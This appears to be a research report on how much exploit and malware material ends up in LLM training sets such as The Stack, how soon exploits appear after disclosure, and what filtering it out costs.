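We found no malware scan of a code training set from 2025 or 2026. The largest new dataset is The Stack v3, which Hugging Face built from a crawl of GitHub that ended in August 2025. The full collection has 224 million repositories, according to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*. The version prepared for training has 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, which Hugging Face says is roughly nine times as many tokens as its predecessor had. Hugging Face describes each processing step, from language detection to the removal of personal information, but does not mention a malware scan. It warns that the data may contain malicious code and that people could use models trained on it to generate malware.

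Malware scans may not be standard practice elsewhere either. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps for preparing code data as language identification, licence screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and deduplication. A developer could still scan the data without reporting the scan.

### What a virus scanner misses

Antivirus companies write signatures mainly to protect computers from files that can run on them. Many of those files are compiled programs, which software has translated from source code into processor instructions. A compiled program shares little text with its source, so a signature for one usually doesn't match the other. Malware collections also strongly favour compiled programs. For example, *SBAN* (2025) needed malware source code for a training set, but several of the collections it used contained none, so the team reconstructed approximate code from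 the programs.

Makers of code training sets keep text and discard compiled programs, which are the files that malware scanners work best on. Scripts are an exception because they are text that a computer can run as written. This may explain why scripts and web pages dominate the StarCoder2 results.

Exploits written as demonstrations are even less likely to match an antivirus signature. Many have never appeared in a real attack, so an antivirus company may have no sample to write one from. Written attack guides contain nothing for a computer to run.

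The language counts support this explanation. Python is not among the ten languages with the most flagged files, and the tenth has 547, so ClamAV flagged at most 547 Python files. The Leiden survey of GitHub found 4,262 original repositories that name a CVE and are written mainly in Python. Under the assumptions of the estimate at the end of this section, at least 2,400 of these qualified for The Stack v2. Even if every flagged Python file came from a different one of those 2,400 repositories, ClamAV would have flagged files in fewer than a quarter of them.

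In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds sensitive operations in a program, such as sending data over a network, and extracts the code that affects them. A language model then judges whether the extracted code is malicious. They ran the tool on about 120,000 GitHub repositories whose star patterns suggest that someone may have bought stars to make them look popular.

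The tool flagged 1,553 repositories, which security researchers then reviewed:

- 502 were false alarms, often legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring.
- 487 described themselves as projects for penetration testing, security research or collecting malware.
- 564 were malicious and had not been reported before.

C, C++ and Python account for two thirds of the 564 malicious repositories, yet none of them is among the ten languages with the most ClamAV detections. The two scans covered different data, so this difference only suggests that signatures miss most malware in source form.

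Zhao and colleagues excluded the 487 self-described projects because they were looking for hidden threats. A count of offensive material would probably include most of them, for a total of up to 1,051, or 0.9 percent of the repositories. This share doesn't generalize to GitHub as a whole because the team chose repositories that were unusually likely to be malicious.

The StarCoder2 count is therefore best read as a lower bound for offensive code, but only a rough one, because it includes spam and an unknown number of false alarms.

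### Malware source code on GitHub

Malware repositories can also be found by what their owners write about them. *SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) searched GitHub for 137 terms, including types of malware and the names of well-known examples, and found 97,375 repositories. A classifier then separated those that contain malware from harmless ones, using words from each repository's title, description, topic labels, file names and README. On labelled examples, the classifier had 89 percent precision and 86 percent recall.

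SourceFinder identified 8,644 malware repositories. In 7,504 of these, more than three quarters of the files were source code. GitHub reported about 32 million public repositories at the time, so the 7,504 were about 0.02 percent of the total.

The published figures are hard to reconcile, however. Three computer scientists examined a random sample of 1,000 of the 97,375 repositories and agreed that 313 were malware. If that sample was representative, the whole collection contained about 30,000 malware repositories, and the classifier found only about a quarter of them, far below its 86 percent recall in the test. The sample may have been unrepresentative for a reason not given in the paper, but the classifier's count of 7,504 could also be far too low.

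SourceFinder's precision may also be lower than reported. Zhao and colleagues reviewed some of its repositories for their own test set. They kept 223 of the 288 in PHP and Go (77 percent) after removing wrong identifications and repositories without actual malicious code. At that precision, about 5,800 of the 7,504 repositories would actually contain malware. The number of malware source repositories in 2019 could have been anywhere from about 6,000 to 30,000.

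Rokon and colleagues also found that the number of new malware repositories grew from 117 in 2010 to 620 in 2014 and 2,166 in 2018. Keyloggers, which record what someone types, were the most common type. Most repositories attracted little attention, and three quarters had fewer than three stars. Counting repositories can understate how much malware they contain because a few were collections. The most popular one held the source code of 80 pieces of malware.

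#### "For educational purposes only"

Many people who publish attack tools add a note that the code is for education. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (Masud, 2024) found 35,200 repositories with such notes, excluding forks. ChatGPT labelled 9,294 of them as malicious.

ChatGPT classified only the 22,200 of these repositories that had both a description and a README, and it labeled 42 percent of those malicious. The usual figure of 26 percent is the share of all the repositories, including the unclassified ones. Masud asked for each label twice and counted a repository only if both answers were "malicious". The model could also answer "benign" or "gray-area", so the count leaves out repositories that it labeled ambiguous.

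ChatGPT received only each repository's title, description and README, not its code, so it may have labelled some repositories as malicious because they claimed to contain malware, even if they didn't. A manual check of 100 repositories with this label found that 85 were malicious. If that rate holds for all 9,294, about 7,900 are malicious.

Keyloggers were again the largest group, with 1,071 repositories. SourceFinder's list probably includes some of the same projects, so adding the two counts would overstate the total. Nobody has published the size of the overlap.

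An author's intent to teach or to harm makes little difference in a training set. A model can learn the same things from a working keylogger whether or not it carries an educational notice.

### Which repositories enter a training set

#### Licences

The first version of The Stack contained only permissively licensed code. The second and third also include code without a licence. This was the main change between the first two versions. In the 32 languages that Lozhkov and colleagues compare, the deduplicated data grew from 181 million to 784 million files between those versions, though some of the growth came from newer code and a different source archive.

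Including unlicensed code probably let in a lot of offensive material, because people who upload a quick exploit demonstration or leaked malware have little reason to choose a licence. Nobody has published the share of exploit repositories that lack one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A stricter licence rule would keep such code out. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) takes code from The Stack v2 but accepts only open licences, and every licence found in a repository must qualify. This excludes any proof of concept whose author did not choose a licence, along with a large amount of harmless code, but not the attack tools that professional developers publish under open licences.

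Licence rules also fail when people copy code. If someone copies a copyleft exploit into a new repository without its licence file, the software may classify the copy as unlicensed and accept it.

#### Duplicates and quality filters

Deduplication removes most forks. The Stack v3 also downloaded a fork only if it had at least five stars. That rule would probably exclude most of the forks in the Leiden count, since few exploit repositories have any stars.

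Deduplication leaves at least one copy of an exploit in the dataset, though, so models can still learn from it. Training can also repeat that copy. The largest StarCoder2 model went through its training data about 4.5 times, so it processed each remaining copy four or five times.

Some quality filters may remove exploits by accident. For instance, The Stack v2 drops files with very long passages of encoded data, which appear in some exploits and malware as well as in many harmless programs. Both recent versions of The Stack also replace passwords, keys and internet addresses with placeholders. This protects people's personal information but leaves the rest of an exploit unchanged.

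#### Removals by the host

If GitHub removes a repository, the effect on a training set depends on when and how the code was collected. The Stack v2 can include repositories that went offline after Software Heritage saved them. The Stack v3 comes directly from GitHub, so it cannot include repositories that went offline before the crawl reached them.

Dataset makers can also remove code after release. According to BigCode, version 1.3 of the original Stack, released in 2026, leaves out repositories from users and organisations that are no longer on GitHub. The removal affects only developers who download the new version. It also has little effect on exploits whose authors are still on GitHub, and GitHub rarely removes exploit repositories.

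### An estimate for The Stack v2

The share of exploit repositories in The Stack v2 has not been measured directly, but a rough estimate is possible from the number on GitHub. It starts from the 7,000 to 12,000 separately published repositories with real attack material that name a CVE from 2016 to 2024, and rests on four assumptions:

1. Between 80 and 90 percent were online before September 2023, when the archive copy behind The Stack v2 was made. The Leiden searches ran until August 2024, and people have uploaded exploits throughout the period.
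2. Between 70 and 90 percent have a permissive licence or none. This is a guess.
3. Software Heritage had saved all of them, and at least one useful file from each survived deduplication and filtering. Both are probably slightly too generous.
4. The Stack v2 draws on between 137 and 224 million repositories. The lower figure is the number used for the first version, as Synced (2022) reports, and the higher is the number in the full third version.

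| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real exploit repositories on GitHub | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Online before September 2023 | 5,600 | 10,800 |
| With an accepted licence or none | 3,900 | 9,700 |
| All repositories | 224 million | 137 million |
| Share | 0.002% | 0.007% |

Between one in 57,000 and one in 14,000 repositories would therefore be an exploit repository. The main uncertainty is the number of real exploits. Even if the licence assumption is wrong and only a third qualify, the low estimate would fall to about 0.001 percent.

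The share of tokens is probably similar. The exploit repositories hold an estimated 28 to 51 million tokens before filtering, which is at most 0.007 percent of the about 775 billion tokens in the source code for the largest StarCoder2 model. A few very large repositories could raise that share.

This estimate leaves out malware and attack tools that name no CVE. At the low end, if there are 6,000 malware source repositories and 70 percent have an accepted licence or none, they and the 3,900 exploit repositories would make up about 0.004 percent of The Stack v2. At the high end, if there are 30,000 malware source repositories plus 7,900 "educational" ones, with no overlap, and 90 percent qualify, the share would be about 0.03 percent.

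Even the high figure may be too low, because SourceFinder's data ends in 2019, four years before the cutoff for The Stack v2. The number of new malware repositories per year had more than tripled in the four years to 2018.

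## How soon after disclosure does attack material appear?

Exploits for a prominent vulnerability can appear in public within hours of disclosure, but about four fifths of vulnerabilities seem never to get a public exploit. Copies of an exploit can keep appearing for years. Half of the GitHub repositories that name a single CVE appeared more than two months after the CVE was published, and about a quarter appeared more than a year after. Training sets lag behind by several months to more than a year, so they contain little about the newest vulnerabilities.

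### The usual order of events

A CVE identifier often exists before the public knows about the vulnerability, because an organisation can reserve one while developers prepare a fix. Disclosure normally happens when the CVE record is published. Researchers then study the description and the fix, and one of them may publish a proof of concept. Other people fork it or write their own versions, bloggers explain it, and Metasploit's contributors may turn it into a module. Crawlers later collect some of these pages and repositories, and developers train models on them.

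Few vulnerabilities go through all these stages. Metasploit added 139 modules in 2025, about one for every 340 CVEs published that year. There seem to be no figures on how long write-ups and modules usually take to appear.

A proof of concept can also appear before the vulnerability's CVE record. Dang and colleagues describe one that was posted on the exploit site CXSecurity on 22 February 2022, three months before the CVE record was published. Nobody promptly added the CVE identifier to the post, so a search by CVE would have missed it.

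### How many vulnerabilities become public, and how many get an exploit

The number of new CVEs has grown quickly. The figures up to 2024 in this table are entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, as listed in Robin The's thesis. The last two figures are estimates.

| Period | CVEs |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 10,560 |
| 2020 | 20,641 |
| 2023 | 30,158 |
| 2024 | 38,675 |
| 2025 | About 47,000 |
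| First half of 2026 | About 35,000 |

The estimates come from VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws with evidence of real attacks. The company reports how many it adds and what share of all new CVEs this equals:

- VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counts 432 additions in the first half of 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the ratio for that period as 1.9 percent, which implies about 23,000 CVEs.
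- In the first half of 2026, there were 495 additions and the ratio was 1.4 percent, which implies about 35,000 CVEs.
- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that this was 45 percent more than in the preceding six months, which must therefore have had about 24,000.

Because VulnCheck rounds the ratios, the total for 2025 could be from 46,000 to 49,000, and the figure for early 2026 from 34,000 to 37,000. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will have about 70,000 CVEs, more than twice as many as 2023. Serious flaws are increasing too. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 high and critical disclosures in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier.

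Most of these vulnerabilities will probably never have a public exploit. Dang and colleagues found proofs of concept for 49,667 of the 234,982 CVEs published by July 2024, or 21 percent. More than half of the 49,667 had only one proof of concept. The true share could be higher, because only 18.5 percent of the reports they collected named a CVE, and some of the others probably concern vulnerabilities that have CVEs.

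More recent data give a similar share. By the end of 2025, VulnCheck (2026) had tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of that year's CVEs, or about 22 percent of an estimated 47,000. These CVEs had been public for about six months on average, while the older ones in the first count had many years for exploits to appear. Exploits may now appear faster, but VulnCheck may also search more thoroughly than Dang and colleagues did. VulnCheck also links much of the recent growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

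If a fifth of the CVEs from 2026 get an exploit, about 14,000 of them will have one. But the share could fall if AI tools are finding many flaws that nobody considers worth exploiting.

### When repositories appear on GitHub

Robin The's thesis compares the creation date of each repository in the Leiden collection with the date the National Vulnerability Database published the CVE. This works only for repositories that name a single CVE, of which there were 76,741. The thesis also excludes repositories created more than a year before publication or more than three years after it, leaving 71,457.

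| Days after CVE publication | Share of repositories created by then | Average share created per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 39% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 46% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 56% | 0.2% |
| 180 | 65% | 0.12% |
| 365 | 76% | 0.06% |

The median repository appears about 70 days after disclosure. People create repositories more than 100 times as fast on the first day as in the second half of the year, but 11 percent of the repositories still appear in that second half.

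Most of the repositories in the table are forks with their own creation dates, so these delays mainly show when people copied an exploit rather than when it first appeared, which must have been earlier. A separate table for originals would be more useful for estimating when new material appears, but the thesis doesn't include one.

The data make the delays look shorter than they were. Leaving out repositories created more than three years after disclosure removes the longest delays. If all 5,284 excluded repositories were that late, the share created within a year would fall from 76 to about 71 percent. The newest flaws had also been public for only a few months when the team collected the data, so late repositories for them hadn't had time to appear.

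#### Repositories older than their CVE

Another 6,045 repositories, or about 8 percent, were created before the database published the CVE. The table seems to leave them out, since they alone would account for its entire first row. Their number begins to rise slightly about 20 days before publication.

Many of these repositories probably do not predate disclosure. The organisation that assigns a CVE can announce the flaw before it appears in the national database. MITRE, which supervises the CVE system, assigned the CVEs for only 27 percent of the repositories. The rest came from other organisations, including Red Hat, Microsoft and Apple, which often publish their own notices. Some owners may also have added a CVE identifier to a repository they had created for another purpose. The share of exploits that were public before disclosure is therefore likely well below 8 percent.

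### Repositories that come and go

From 30 April 2024 to 30 November 2025, Robin The also ran a daily search for repositories that name CVEs from 2018 to 2024. It produced complete results on 477 of 580 days. GitHub's limits on automated searches caused most of the gaps. On some other days GitHub returned only part of the results, so the thesis smooths out sudden drops that quickly reversed.

The total number of repositories stayed roughly constant over these 19 months even though people kept creating new ones, so removals must have roughly balanced additions. Most of the new repositories concerned CVEs from 2024, followed by those from 2023. Repositories disappeared from every year's results. The largest groups were still those for older CVEs, such as those from 2019 and 2021.

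A repository that disappears may have been deleted, renamed or made private, or GitHub's search may have stopped returning it. Removals seemed to increase in late summer 2024, possibly because the search failed for 22 days that August. When the search resumed, all the repositories that had disappeared during those days would have been counted at once.

Because of this turnover, an archive that keeps old copies gradually collects more exploits than GitHub has online on any single day. It can also save material that is online only briefly. Peterson says GitHub removed almost every malicious repository that VulnCheck reported, usually within a week, but a crawler could have copied a repository before it was removed.

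The daily search didn't cover CVEs from 2025 or 2026, so it missed the newest exploits. Peterson writes that people now add dozens of exploit repositories to GitHub every day, and more after a major disclosure.

### When attacks begin

Attackers can exploit a flaw before any exploit for it is public. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups the flaws the company added to its list by the time between CVE publication and the first evidence of an attack. The table shows the percentage of flaws in each group.

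| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years later | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years later | 26% | 19% |

The median delay fell from 120 to 80 days, but the share of flaws attacked within the first month rose only from 38.0 to 38.6 percent. The median fell because a larger share of first attacks came between one month and one year after publication, and fewer involved flaws more than two years old. Garrity interprets the drop as faster exploitation, but it is weak evidence that attackers need less time to exploit a new flaw.

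The share attacked on or before the day of publication has also gone up and down. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 23.6 percent for 2024, so the higher figure for 2025 may have been an exception. All these dates depend on when someone noticed an attack, and the first attack could have happened earlier.

Some exploits that attackers use don't become public. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. A model can't learn those exploits from public code, even if its training data is recent.

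### PHP2Shell, from first signs to attacks

Events do not always follow the usual order. A recent example is PHP2Shell, the nickname for two critical flaws (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619) in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the dates up to the patch.

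- 2024: While fixing a problem found in an outside audit, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. Nobody found a practical way to exploit it.
- 30 July 2026: The security company Calif began another audit.
- 11 August: A researcher at Calif reported a way to take control of a server remotely. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.
- 17 October: Amazon later dated the first exploitation attempts it saw to this day, as Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reports.
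- 20 October: The two CVE identifiers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC. The PHP team announced a release for 14:00 UTC the next day, according to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. Supposed proofs of concept spread that evening, but the foundation found none that worked.
- 21 October: The PHP team released the patches. By 19:00 UTC, public repositories claimed to contain proofs of concept, though Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) notes that their effectiveness varied.
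- 26 October: Attacks had succeeded on a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.
- 28 October: The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reports. The same day, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

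Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies circulated even after the company deleted it. The leak forced the foundation to bring the release forward by a day. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the video helped others develop exploits faster. The software company Chainguard then distributed the fix before the official release, so attackers could study it while most PHP users were still waiting. Neither event explains the attempts on 17 October, which came before the identifiers began to circulate.

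Attack attempts became common well before there was good evidence of success. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity shortly after the patches. By the morning of 26 October, one research group's decoy systems had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. But two days after the patches, experts told Greig that most of the available proofs of concept worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos retracted a report of a successful attack, and Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency had involved PHP2Shell.

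The successful attacks recorded by 26 October were also a limited test, because the researcher counted the 35 attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easier to exploit. The most reliable exploit known at that point was private. The security company Trail of Bits said it had an exploit that worked on normally configured servers but had not released it.

Claimed exploits appeared within hours of the patches, but the first confirmed successes came days later. The Leiden delays may also understate how long working exploits take to appear, because they are based on the dates repositories were created. An owner can create an empty repository on the first day and add working code weeks later or not at all.

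### Has AI shortened the delay?

PHP2Shell is one of the clearer cases in which AI seems to have led to an exploit sooner. PHP's developers had found no way to exploit the flaw in 2024, but Calif reported a working method 12 days after it began its audit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits both a new group of researchers and their use of AI. The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the new researchers, because PHP's team in 2024 was small and had many other duties, while Calif specialises in finding such flaws.

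The companies involved kept details of the PHP flaws secret until patches were ready because current AI models can write exploits for new flaws so quickly (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). However, a week of intense work by attackers and researchers, much of it with AI, did not lead to mass exploitation. This suggests that AI can speed up the work without immediately producing a reliable exploit for every server.

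Across all vulnerabilities, the evidence of faster attacks is weaker. Garrity counts about 200 CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That is close to the figures for 2024 and 2025, even though far more CVEs became public. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with the help of AI, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same as the overall ratio. Many of the 1,061 are recent, so attackers could still exploit more of them.

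Many flaws found by AI are also not public yet. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, but Garrity could link only 126 to a published CVE. Some of the others may be duplicates or false alarms. If many are real, their disclosure could lead to many new exploits long after the models found the flaws.

### From publication to training

The Common Crawl snapshots that RedSage searched are five to six weeks apart on average. If the crawler visits a site for every snapshot, it captures a new page there about three weeks after publication, on average. Many pages take longer to be captured because each snapshot covers only part of the web.

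Preparing the data and training a model usually take longer than this. Suryanto and colleagues published RedSage in 2026, at least a year after the last crawl they searched for security text. StarCoder2 came out about five months after the archive copy that supplied its code. A developer who trains on The Stack v3 now gets code that is at least 15 months old and contains nothing about PHP2Shell.

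Large developers can shorten the lag by running their own crawlers. They often publish a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which most of its training data ends. In recent years, the cutoff has usually been between a few months and a year before release.

The Leiden delays give an estimate of how many exploit repositories a code dataset misses because of its cutoff. For a flaw disclosed 30 days before the cutoff, 39 percent of the repositories that will appear within three years already exist at the cutoff, and for one disclosed 180 days before, 65 percent do. If vulnerabilities become public at a steady rate, the average for the year before the cutoff is about 60 percent.

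The missing 40 percent matters less than it seems, because most of it is forks that deduplication would remove anyway. The dataset may already contain the original exploit, so a filter has to find material on recent flaws as well as old ones. The larger gap is material on flaws disclosed after the cutoff. Each new crawl a developer adds will bring in some of this, along with more material to filter.

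The first material to appear after disclosure may not be very instructive. A training set that ended in September 2026 would contain nothing public about PHP2Shell. One that ended a month later could contain plenty of news coverage, the official advisories, and repositories with exploits that worked only in a laboratory or not at all.

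## What does one filtering pass cost in computing and in lost text?

Running a small classifier over all of FineWeb takes less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a mid-sized model. Removing everything RedSage's classifier flags as security text would discard about 0.5 percent of the tokens. Both are feasible for a large developer. Labels that separate attack from defence are harder to get, and most of the pages a filter misclassifies are ones that defenders use.

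### The computing bill

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token, so a classifier with N parameters needs about 2ND operations to process D tokens. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4ND.

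The RedSage team's classifier, ModernBERT-base, has about 149 million parameters. For the 17.2 trillion tokens it searched, the rule gives

2 × 149 million × 17.2 trillion ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ operations

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The search therefore takes about 0.7 percent as much computing as the training. If a developer filters and trains on the same text, D cancels out, and this share equals the classifier's size divided by three times the model's size. For ModernBERT-base, that is 5 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.07 percent for one with 70 billion. For large models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count toward the model's size.

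Scanning the 4.9 trillion tokens of code in The Stack v3 with the same classifier would add only about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2 percent of the computation in the training run above.

### What a biology filter cost

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, published a detailed bill for a similar filter. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. Their pipeline has two stages:

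1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training set without further checks. These were 91.6 percent of the documents for the main part of training.
2. ModernBERT-large, a classifier with 395 million parameters, scores the rest, and the program removes those above a threshold.

The team estimates that filtering took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 percent of the operations used in training. The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage is slightly lower than the standard method would give. The team's training software repeated some calculations to save memory, so it used 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of the standard 6. Using 6, filtering took 1.2 percent as many operations as training.

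Running the classifier took about 30 percent of the filter's compute. Most of the rest went to preparing labelled examples with large language models. The compute for this preparation doesn't grow with the amount of text to filter, so it would be less than 0.03 percent of the compute for the 8-billion-parameter training run described above.

The operation count leaves out much of the time filtering takes. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. Training one model took about 15,600, so filtering took 18 percent as much processor time as training. At the speed the processors reached during training, the classifier's arithmetic would have taken only about 38 processor-hours.

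The team doesn't break down the remaining time, but some of it probably went into loading text and running the keyword search, which uses ordinary processors. The same could happen with FineWeb. At training speed, the RedSage search would take about 2,550 processor-hours, but the developer has to supply the classifier with about 47 terabytes of files. To keep the bill low, the developer has to keep the expensive processors busy.

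Preparing the text can also take more computing than classifying it. Kassianik and colleagues found that extracting clean text from raw files was the slowest and most computationally demanding part of their pipeline. Developers have to extract text for any training set, though, so filtering doesn't add this step.

### Filtering in stages

Kassianik and colleagues also followed a keyword search with a classifier, but their search passed any text that matched at least one of about 800 terms. The biology team let in less unrelated text by requiring two matches. They also dropped terms that were too common in harmless biology papers.

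A filter for attack material may need a third stage, in which a large language model picks it out from the flagged security text. The table compares several pipelines for the 17.2 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The last column again uses the 8-billion-parameter training run.

| Pipeline | Operations (10²¹) | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base on everything | 5.1 | 0.7% |
| Keywords, then ModernBERT-base | 0.9 | 0.1% |
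| The same, then a 70-billion-parameter model on all flagged text | 13.5 | 1.9% |
| The same, but with copies removed before the last stage | 3.7 | 0.5% |
| A 70-billion-parameter model on everything | 2,400 | 330% |

The table assumes that the keyword search passes on 17.5 percent of the tokens. This figure comes from the biology filter, whose reported compute use implies that its classifier processed about 88 billion of 500 billion tokens. Only 8.4 percent of the documents reached the classifier, so they must have been about twice as long as average, which is plausible because a longer document is more likely to contain two of the terms. A list of security terms could pass on more or less text.

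The third and fourth rows assume that the classifier flags the same text as RedSage's did, which was 89.8 billion tokens with copies and perhaps 20 billion without. The large model costs about 470 times as much per token as ModernBERT-base, so running it on more than about 0.2 percent of the text costs more than running ModernBERT-base on all of it. RedSage's classifier flagged 0.52 percent.

Deduplication is therefore most useful just before the last stage, because the large model can classify one copy of each page and the developer can apply the result to the others. A 70-billion-parameter model could process the Primus team's deduplicated text with 0.05 percent of the training compute.

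Filtering only the text used later in training would save little and lose much of the benefit. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by removing medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering that began 40 percent of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

Mahara selected whole websites by their links, partly because classifying the whole web may be too expensive for small teams. That cost is less of an obstacle for anyone who can afford to train a large model.

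### Labels that separate attack from defence

Labeling text as related to security in general takes little computing. Kassianik and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, to label 26,000 documents as related or unrelated to cybersecurity. Each document had fewer than 1,024 tokens, so the whole set had at most 27 million tokens. The RedSage team took its labels from forum categories and tags, which required almost no extra work.

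Neither set of labels shows whether a document helps attackers. Suryanto and colleagues labelled 4,032 hand-picked documents as offensive, but they labelled whole sources, so a tutorial site's advice on preventing an attack got the same label as its instructions for carrying one out.

The biology filter gives an idea of what expert labels cost. It started from 24,453 papers that experts had linked to dangerous biology and 66,360 on general biology. Both sets come from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer could build an attack filter starting from WMDP's collection on offensive cybersecurity, which O'Brien and colleagues used as an example of text their biology filter should keep.

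Expert-chosen papers were not enough to train the classifier, because most web pages don't look like scientific articles. The team used one language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news articles, and another to label about 75,000 web pages. The final training set had 198,184 documents.

If two security experts each labelled 26,000 documents at two minutes per document, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A language model could do most of the labelling for much less, but experts would still have to write the rules and check a sample.

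#### Agreement between labellers

The filtering rules have to cover many borderline cases. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology as medical but excluded public health and psychology. A security team would have to decide whether offensive material includes an exploit followed by its fix, or a detection rule that contains part of an attack. Two experts could apply the same definition and still disagree about these cases.

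Simple agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are when one category is rare. Suppose that each of two experts labels 10 percent of a set of documents as offensive, and that they agree on 90 percent of the documents. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on 82 percent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

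(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.44 is poor for labels used to select a model's training data.

The manual checks of supposedly malicious code repositories offer a loose comparison. They confirmed 85 percent of ChatGPT's labels but only a third of the virus scanners' flags. These figures compare people with programs, and two experts sorting attack guides from defensive ones might agree with each other more or less often.

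Even a small increase in labeling errors can make a filter much less effective, as Rathi and Radford found when they randomly reversed some of the labels from their best classifier. That classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. But the labels didn't have to be very detailed. Classifiers trained on one label per document or sentence were only slightly worse at finding individual medical tokens than classifiers trained on token labels. A security team could therefore ask experts to label whole documents and still build a filter that works on individual tokens.

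### How much harmless text a filter removes

A developer who removes everything RedSage's classifier flags loses 89.8 billion tokens. The best-known attack guides, write-ups and exploit archives account for at most about 1 billion of these, including copies. Even if the true amount were ten times as large, almost 90% of the removed text would not be attack material.

A filter aimed only at attack material could keep most of this text only if it had very few false positives. Suppose 1 million of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents contain attack material. Those documents would total about 10 billion tokens if they were as long as RedSage's offensive documents. The next table shows the result for a filter that finds 90 percent of the documents with attack material.

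| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Harmless documents lost | Share of all documents | Lost for each attack document removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 245 million | 1% | 272 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24.5 million | 0.1% | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 million | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 245,000 | 0.001% | 0.3 |

RedSage's classifier, which only had to recognise security text, wrongly flagged about 12 in 1,000 non-security texts in its test and at most 5 in 1,000 on FineWeb. A filter with a similar error rate would discard more than 100 harmless documents for each attack document, but would remove at most about 1 percent of the dataset.

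False positives aren't spread evenly across the web. A filter for attack material is much more likely to remove an explanation of how to detect an intruder than to remove a recipe. For example, the biology filter's keyword list flagged 8.4 percent of documents in the web data, but more than half of the harmless documents in a test on research papers and rewritten versions of them. Most of those harmless documents were about biology. The "more than half" figure is inferred from the list's 98 percent recall and 58 percent precision on the test.

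For security, the share of harmless security pages that a filter removes is therefore a more informative measure. RedSage flagged 125 million documents, and this table treats all of them as harmless security pages because attack material is a small part of them.

| Security pages wrongly removed | Documents lost | Tokens lost | Share of FineWeb's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 million | 1.8 billion | 0.01% |
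| 10% | 12.5 million | 9 billion | 0.05% |
| 25% | 31 million | 22 billion | 0.13% |
| 50% | 62 million | 45 billion | 0.26% |

At a rate of 50 percent, the model would lose half of its defensive security text, but the dataset would shrink by only about a quarter of a percent.

The same problem affects code. The malware detector MalTotal wrongly flagged many legitimate administration tools, which a coding assistant should be able to help with.

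### Removing tokens instead of documents

Some of the loss comes from deleting a whole document because of one passage. Rathi and Radford tested a more precise method, which filters individual tokens. It can work in two ways:

- With loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the text as context, but the model gets no training in predicting them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces the flagged tokens, so the model never processes them.

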